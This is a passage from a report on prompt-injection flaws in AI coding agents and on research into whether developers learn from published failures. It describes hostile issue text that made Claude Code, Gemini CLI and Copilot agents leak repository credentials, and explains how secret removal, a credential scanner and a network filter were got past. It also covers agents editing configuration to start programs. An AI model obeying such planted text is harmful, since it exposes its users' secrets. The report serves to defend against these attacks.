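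The remedy is to prevent an agent from editing files that control what it may do or which programs will start later. If users need the agent to edit such a file, the tool should ask for separate permission and explain the consequence, for example by asking "Allow this file to start a program next time?" instead of "Allow this edit?"

If a tool protects one file, an attacker may target another. Cursor's command-line agent was the only one in Adversa AI's tests that did not automatically accept MCP servers from a project's configuration. Adversa AI got around this by changing the configuration that applies to all the user's projects. Adversa AI recommends that no project file be able to switch on MCP servers, but a tool also has to protect its global settings.

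### Agents in build systems that read public text

Many software projects run an agent automatically when someone opens an issue or proposes a change. The agent reads text from strangers and may also have access to the project's credentials. Adnan Khan described this danger in Cline's system in February 2026.

On 15 April the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, which showed that AI agents from three vendors shared a weakness. Hostile text made each agent reveal credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. Guan first attacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

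An attack on the first two products could start as soon as the stranger posted the text. With Copilot, someone had to assign the issue to the agent, but GitHub's normal view hid the hostile instructions from that person. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to workflows that run on pull requests from outsiders' forks. Some projects override this default because their agents need the secrets to work.

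GitHub had built the strongest defences. It removed secrets from the commands that Copilot ran, scanned the agent's changes for credentials and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three because the secrets were still available elsewhere on the machine, the scanner missed them when they were encoded, and the network filter allowed Copilot to send code to GitHub as part of its normal operation.

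The vendors' repairs were narrow. Anthropic gave the flaw a critical severity score of 9.4 and paid $100. It said the product was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked only the command Guan used. Guan pointed out that other commands could reveal the same information. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google added protective instructions to Gemini's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged.

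GitHub first closed its report as informative. It reopened the report after Guan showed that Copilot's own code was supposed to prevent the leak, then paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier.

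Researchers presented more attacks on this kind of workflow at the Black Hat security conference in August. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* summarises three failures:

- Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox had started.
- Claude Code leaked data through a website it had permission to contact.
- Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one stage of a workflow into the next.

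Anthropic and Google assigned CVE identifiers this time, while OpenAI did not. There was no confirmed widespread exploitation when the researchers published.

Claude Code's leak and the Copilot attack from April both used a destination that the network filter allowed. A list of approved websites does little to stop data theft if the attacker can read what the agent posts on one of them. The Codex flaw also shows that Guan's omission of Codex in April was not evidence that Codex was safe.

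An agent that reads strangers' text should have as few secrets and powers as possible. ThreatCluster quotes Guan comparing such an agent to a human intern, who would not need production credentials to sort issues. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of trying to block every dangerous one.

For a simple task, developers can separate reading from acting. For example, the agent could choose a label from a fixed list, and a small program that doesn't use a model could then apply it. The program would reject any other output, so a successful prompt injection could do little more than choose the wrong label. If a workflow has several stages, each stage should treat the previous agent's notes as untrusted text.

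An agent that fixes bugs is harder to restrict because it has to run commands and submit code. Developers can still run it on a machine that has no credentials for publishing releases, and require a person to review its changes before a separate system releases them. Cline's system did not separate the agent from the release process in this way.

### Are developers failing to learn from each other?

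The order of publication can make a vendor seem to have ignored a warning that did not yet exist. The table compares the private reports with the first publications.

| Flaw | Private reports | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Git settings in code editors | By September 2021 | March 2022 |
| Git settings in Claude Code, found by Sonar | By December 2025 | 30 April 2026 |
| Planted git.exe in Cursor | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2026 |
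| SymJack | Before 26 May 2026 for most vendors | 26 May 2026 |
| GhostApproval | By 2 March 2026 for at least four vendors | 8 July 2026 |
| GitSpawn | 26 June to 20 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

GhostApproval became public six weeks after SymJack, but at least four vendors had received Wiz's reports on it almost three months before Adversa AI published SymJack. The two cases therefore do not show that vendors failed to learn from SymJack. They are better evidence of how vendors handled private reports. Cursor fixed the problem in its editor but not everywhere, while Anthropic rejected both reports and gradually changed its prompts.

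The Git flaws are much better evidence that lessons are not spreading. Any maker of a coding agent could have read justinsteven's 2022 account or copied VS Code's solution. Sonar then described the same problem in Claude Code eight weeks before Manifold sent its first report. Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes Agent were still vulnerable four months after Sonar's post. Their developers may have missed the post, or seen it without checking their own products.

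OpenAI did better, releasing the fixed Codex command-line tool on 18 May, 18 days after Sonar's post and more than a month before Manifold's first report. Private reports are a more likely explanation for the fix than OpenAI learning from another company's flaw, because OpenAI credited three unrelated groups of researchers for its three CVE identifiers.

Researchers also tend to search where someone has just found a flaw. Guan extended an attack on Claude Code to two other products, and Adversa AI built its first demonstration on Claude Code before trying other tools. Manifold applied a known Git trick to one agent after another. A cluster of similar disclosures can therefore reflect a burst of searching rather than a sudden decline in security, though this doesn't explain why the products had the flaws.

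Overlapping reports were common too. paddo says vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates and concludes that other researchers had found the same flaws independently. But at least one of the five duplicated an internal ticket, so there may have been no other outside researcher in that case. In 2021, justinsteven and two researchers at Sonar also independently settled on the same Git setting.

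A duplicate report means the vendor had already been told about the flaw, which makes a long delay harder to excuse. xAI closed Manifold's report about Grok Build as a duplicate of one from 1 July, which it had dismissed as "informative". The flaw was still there two months later. The problem in this case was how xAI responded, not whether the information reached it.

Nobody can calculate how often developers avoid a published mistake, because researchers rarely list the products that passed their tests. Manifold says it found the Git problem in more agents than it named, so a product missing from the GitSpawn list is not necessarily safe. The clearest successes are VS Code and the JetBrains editors, which since 2021 have required the user to trust a project before the editor runs Git. In March 2022, the developers of fish, a command shell, instead overrode the dangerous setting whenever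 fish called Git.

On balance, the Git cases show a failure to learn from public accounts, while the link cases resulted more from overlapping reports and incomplete fixes. The build-system cases fall somewhere in between. Anthropic and Google were more open in August than in April, but the April fixes had left the agents with most of the powers that made the attacks possible.

Developers could catch many recurring flaws by turning each published flaw into an automatic test. paddo checked Claude Code with a harmless project that would write a marker to a file if the attack worked. A vendor could run similar tests before every release, including tests for flaws found in competitors' products. Such a test could have caught the return of Claude Code's start-up flaw before version 2.1.193 reached users.

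## Does research show that developers learn from published failures?

Research gives only indirect support for the idea that developers learn from published failures. A direct warning makes people more likely to repair a specific problem, and airlines and organisations that launch rockets seem to learn from their own failures. There is much less evidence that one company's published account of a failure makes another company's products safer.

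To learn from another company's published failure, developers have to read the account, understand how it applies to their own product, and act on it. The action then has to lead to fewer failures. Learning can fail at any of these four steps, and may have done so for the makers of coding agents who repeated the Git mistake described in 2022. Most studies measure only one or two of the steps, usually including whether developers acted, because outsiders can often see whether someone has made a repair.

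### Do software teams remember their own failures?

*Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) describes ten interviews with engineers at a national space research centre and five more at organisations in fields such as healthcare and car manufacturing. Software failures in these fields can kill people or destroy a spacecraft, so the teams have more reason than most to learn from them.

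None of the ten engineers at the centre had a formal process for learning from failures. Eight said that writing lessons down was informal and left to the individual. Written lessons were scattered across bug reports, meeting notes and a wiki that most of the engineers barely knew. When they had a problem, they all turned to the same senior colleague. That colleague described questionnaires for reflecting on failures and applying the lessons to new designs, but admitted that people did not use them. Nobody else mentioned the questionnaires.

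All ten said the same kinds of failure came back. One recalled an issue returning after the team had forgotten discussing it five months earlier. Many believed that good general engineering practice was enough to prevent repeats, which gave them less reason to study particular failures.

These interviews are evidence about whether engineers act on lessons and whether failures recur, though the evidence on recurrence comes from the engineers' memories because nobody counted the failures. Two of the ten interviewees also co-wrote the paper, but they did not analyse the interviews. The engineers were mostly talking about their own teams' failures, which they had seen for themselves. Published failures are easier to ignore because they happened to strangers, but a public postmortem is also easier to find than a colleague's meeting notes.

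Understanding is the least studied step. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes engineers at a large technology company discussing a failure that had affected millions of users. The incident report summarised a key lesson as "configuration is code", but the engineers debated what that meant and what the company should do about it. The rule Cline set after its own incident, that staff must test whether an old token still works, is much less open to interpretation.

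### Do projects update after an advisory?

Researchers can check how soon projects that use a vulnerable package move to the fixed version. This measures the third step, acting on a warning, but usually not whether anyone read or understood it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) summarises an exception, a 2018 study by Kula and colleagues in which many developers were unaware of updates or reluctant to make them, even when a security advisory existed.

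Projects seldom stay vulnerable for lack of a fix. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds that 83.1% of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages had a fix before they appeared in public databases. The median fix came 19 days earlier, yet many projects still used old versions long afterwards. For Java packages, *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) classes only 32.6% of cases as "proactive adoption", its best-practice group, and even some projects in that group were slow.

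Some developers deliberately wait a few days before installing any new version in case it is malicious, so a slow update does not always mean that they ignored the warning. A project that waited even one day in March 2026 would have avoided the short-lived tampered releases of LiteLLM.

A fast update doesn't prove that a developer learned anything, either. GitHub's Dependabot automatically proposes updates to a project's packages. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) cites research in which Dependabot accounted for about 65% of dependency management activity. A developer who accepts its proposal can get the fix without reading about the flaw, and may later make the same mistake in their own code.

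### Does it help to warn people directly?

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from repairs that would have happened anyway. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without a legally required privacy setting. They warned randomly chosen owners and left the rest alone for comparison. Of the warned owners, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the others.

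The wording and the sender made a large difference. After computer scientists emailed them about privacy, 33.9% of owners made the change, compared with 76.3% after a university law group sent a letter about legal compliance. These rates are high, but the repair was easy and the problem carried a legal risk, so owners of software with an ordinary security flaw may respond less often.

*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers warned the owners of websites where attackers had placed deceptive PDF files. About 29.6% of the warned group's files disappeared, versus 6.1% of the comparison group's.

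Results vary widely between campaigns. The table gives examples by year of study, taken from *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025). Unlike the two comparisons above, these shares include repairs that owners might have made without a warning.

| Year | People warned | Share who fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Network operators exposed to Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software | 57% |
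| 2016 | Owners of vulnerable WordPress sites | 25.8% |
| 2017 | Operators of name servers with insecure update settings | Up to 20% |
| 2019 | An internet provider's customers, by email | 75.1% |
| 2019 | The same provider's customers, by placing them in a quarantine network | 86.6% |
| 2024 | Operators of misconfigured servers for smart devices | 2.25% |

The Heartbleed figure makes warnings look more effective than they usually are. The researchers sent them three weeks after a famous disclosure, and left out 56% of the vulnerable machines they had detected because the administrators probably could not repair them.

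A trusted intermediary can help get vulnerabilities fixed. In *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), researchers ran three campaigns, largely through national computer security response teams, and published statistics that let the teams compare their progress. By the end, about 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable name servers were fixed, though some of those repairs might have happened without the campaigns.

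People may understand a warning and still decide that the problem is not theirs. For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed staff at 24 web-hosting companies and web agencies. Most handled warnings routinely, but they regarded flaws in a customer's website as the customer's responsibility. Low hosting fees gave them little reason to do more. AI vendors have argued similarly when rejecting reports as outside their threat model.

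All these warnings were about a problem in the recipient's own system. A public postmortem describes someone else's system, so readers have to check their own. In the survey by Maass and colleagues, 19.5% of the owners said they had not known their site ran Google Analytics. They would have had no reason to think that an article about Google Analytics settings applied to them. Publishing a postmortem therefore probably has less effect than sending a direct warning.

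### What do airline accidents and rocket launches show?

To measure the fourth step, researchers need reliable records of failures over many years. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes in the official reports into 23 categories and calculated how varied each airline's causes had been:

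*diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. A single cause gives a score of 0, and four causes from four different categories give ln 4, or about 1.39.

Haunschild and Sullivan compared each airline's score over the previous three years with its current accident and incident rate, adjusting for differences such as the airline's size, age and number of earlier events. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a large effect given the average rate of 4.07.

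An airline whose failures vary may look for a deeper cause instead of blaming the pilot. One executive told the researchers about two accidents in the same year. In one, a pilot took off without having the ice removed, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. The airline eventually traced both to its pressure on staff to leave on time.

More experience with one type of error generally did not reduce errors of that type, except in accidents with a single cause. This is discouraging for makers of coding agents, because flaws in these agents often depend on several conditions at once, such as a hostile file, a misleading prompt and an agent that can change its own settings.

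The study's evidence about learning from other airlines is weaker. Airlines that flew many types of aircraft had fewer accidents as the industry gained experience, while those with simpler fleets did not. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the distance all airlines had carried passengers, not by whether anyone had read an accident report. They acknowledge that better technology or regulatory changes could also explain the improvement.

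Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. They used logistic regression to estimate the chance of a launch failing from the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. These percentages describe how quickly the effect of past launches weakened in the model, as the study didn't test what engineers remembered.

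Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learn poorly from near misses. NASA did little when the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam in 2002, because the mission succeeded. After the same problem destroyed Columbia and killed its crew the following year, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai advised organisations to study small failures before a major one happens (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Most published flaws in AI developer tools are near misses, because a researcher found them before any known attack.

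### Could the learning be a statistical illusion?

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that a common method can detect learning where there is none. The method predicts the next result from running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied it to random sequences of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, and often found a statistically significant effect.

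The attempts after the second failure, up to and including the third, are a string of successes that ends in a failure. Within that group, a higher count of past successes therefore goes with a higher chance of failure. The same is true between any other two consecutive failures. To keep the overall failure rate constant, the calculation has to offset this pattern by making past failures appear protective.

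Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to data on American liver transplants. Past deaths appeared to improve later results, but the apparent benefit roughly doubled when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. With a better method, they found little evidence that transplant centres learned from deaths.

Bennett and Snyder cite both the airline and the launch studies as using methods similar to those they criticize, though they say their results do not necessarily refute either one. The launch study is more open to their criticism because it uses totals of both successes and failures. The airline study, by Haunschild and Sullivan, counted only the previous three years' events, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend, and its main result concerns the variety of failures rather than the number. Its finding about industry experience is less secure because it depends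 on a running total.

The committee that honoured Bennett and Snyder's paper said in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) that interview studies are more informative on this question than uncorrected statistical ones. That makes the repeated failures at the space research centre harder to dismiss.

### What do airlines have that AI toolmakers lack?

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents independently of the airlines and publishes its reports. Federal rules define what counts as an accident or an incident. The reports describe what happened and often list causes using standard codes, so researchers could compare events at hundreds of airlines. They could also calculate the number of events per departure.

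AI toolmakers mostly decide whether to publish a postmortem and what to put in it. CVE records have a shared format, but they contain little about why a company's safeguards failed. Nobody publishes a usage figure comparable to aviation's count of departures, such as the number of times people ran a coding agent on an unfamiliar repository. A rise in reported flaws may therefore reflect heavier use or more searching rather than less safe tools. Aviation had a similar problem when the number of reported incidents rose substantially after the Federal Aviation Administration introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984.

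Outside pressure also seems to affect learning. *No Firm Is an Island* examines large airlines worldwide from 1981 to 2011 and concludes that the strength and activity of outside monitors influenced how fast the airlines learned from failures. The European Union's new reporting duty gives AI toolmakers some outside supervision, but the reports are not published, so competitors cannot study them the way airlines study accident reports.

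Good records and strict regulation still do not guarantee that companies learn from each other. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the water deflector in the Concorde's landing gear area. When an Air France Concorde crashed five years later, investigators found that the airline had not made those changes, as Haunschild and Sullivan recount.

### How could researchers measure learning among AI toolmakers?

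None of these studies measures whether a public postmortem changed what other makers of AI tools did. Such a study may exist, and if not, one would be practical to run.

Researchers could run a harmless test for one published flaw on old releases of every coding agent to find when each maker fixed it. They would then compare makers that had seen the published account with makers that had not. Links to the account in a project's bug reports would be better evidence that a maker had seen it than developers' memories. The researchers would also need the dates of any private reports to the makers, because those could explain a fix just as well.

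This comparison would have a serious weakness, because companies that read about other companies' flaws probably also have better security teams and might have fixed the flaw quickly anyway. An experiment would avoid this problem, but there are too few coding agents for one. Researchers could run one on MCP servers instead, because there are thousands.

Researchers would select projects that fail the test and randomly divide them into three groups. They would send the public postmortem to maintainers in the first group, warn those in the second directly that their project has the flaw, and send nothing to those in the third until the study ends. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether the postmortem helps, and comparing the first and second would show how much more a direct warning achieves.

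| Step | What the researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| Read | Whether the maintainer opened the postmortem |
| Understood | Whether the maintainer could correctly say if the project had the flaw |
| Acted on | The date of the first release that passed the test |
| Fewer failures | The number of related flaws that a fixed set of tests found a year later |

If 30% of projects fixed the flaw after receiving the postmortem and 6% fixed it without one, a study would need about 40 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the postmortem raised the rate only to 15%, it would need about 180 in each group. Both sample sizes are feasible for a study of MCP servers.

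Maintainers in different groups might talk to each other. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that this can happen on social media or when one provider runs several recipients' systems. Maass and colleagues put all of an owner's websites in the same group, and researchers could do the same with a maintainer's projects.

Leaving some maintainers without a warning is harder to justify. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) delayed warnings to its comparison group until the study ended, arguing that the added risk was minor and that earlier warnings would have made the results impossible to interpret. For MCP servers, researchers should choose a flaw that is already public and unlikely to cause serious harm, limit the delay to a few weeks, and warn everyone immediately if attacks begin. This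 would make the fourth step harder to measure, because every group would have received a warning long before the final tests. To solve this, the researchers could give the third group only the direct warning when the delay ends, without the postmortem, and check a year later which maintainers had avoided related mistakes.
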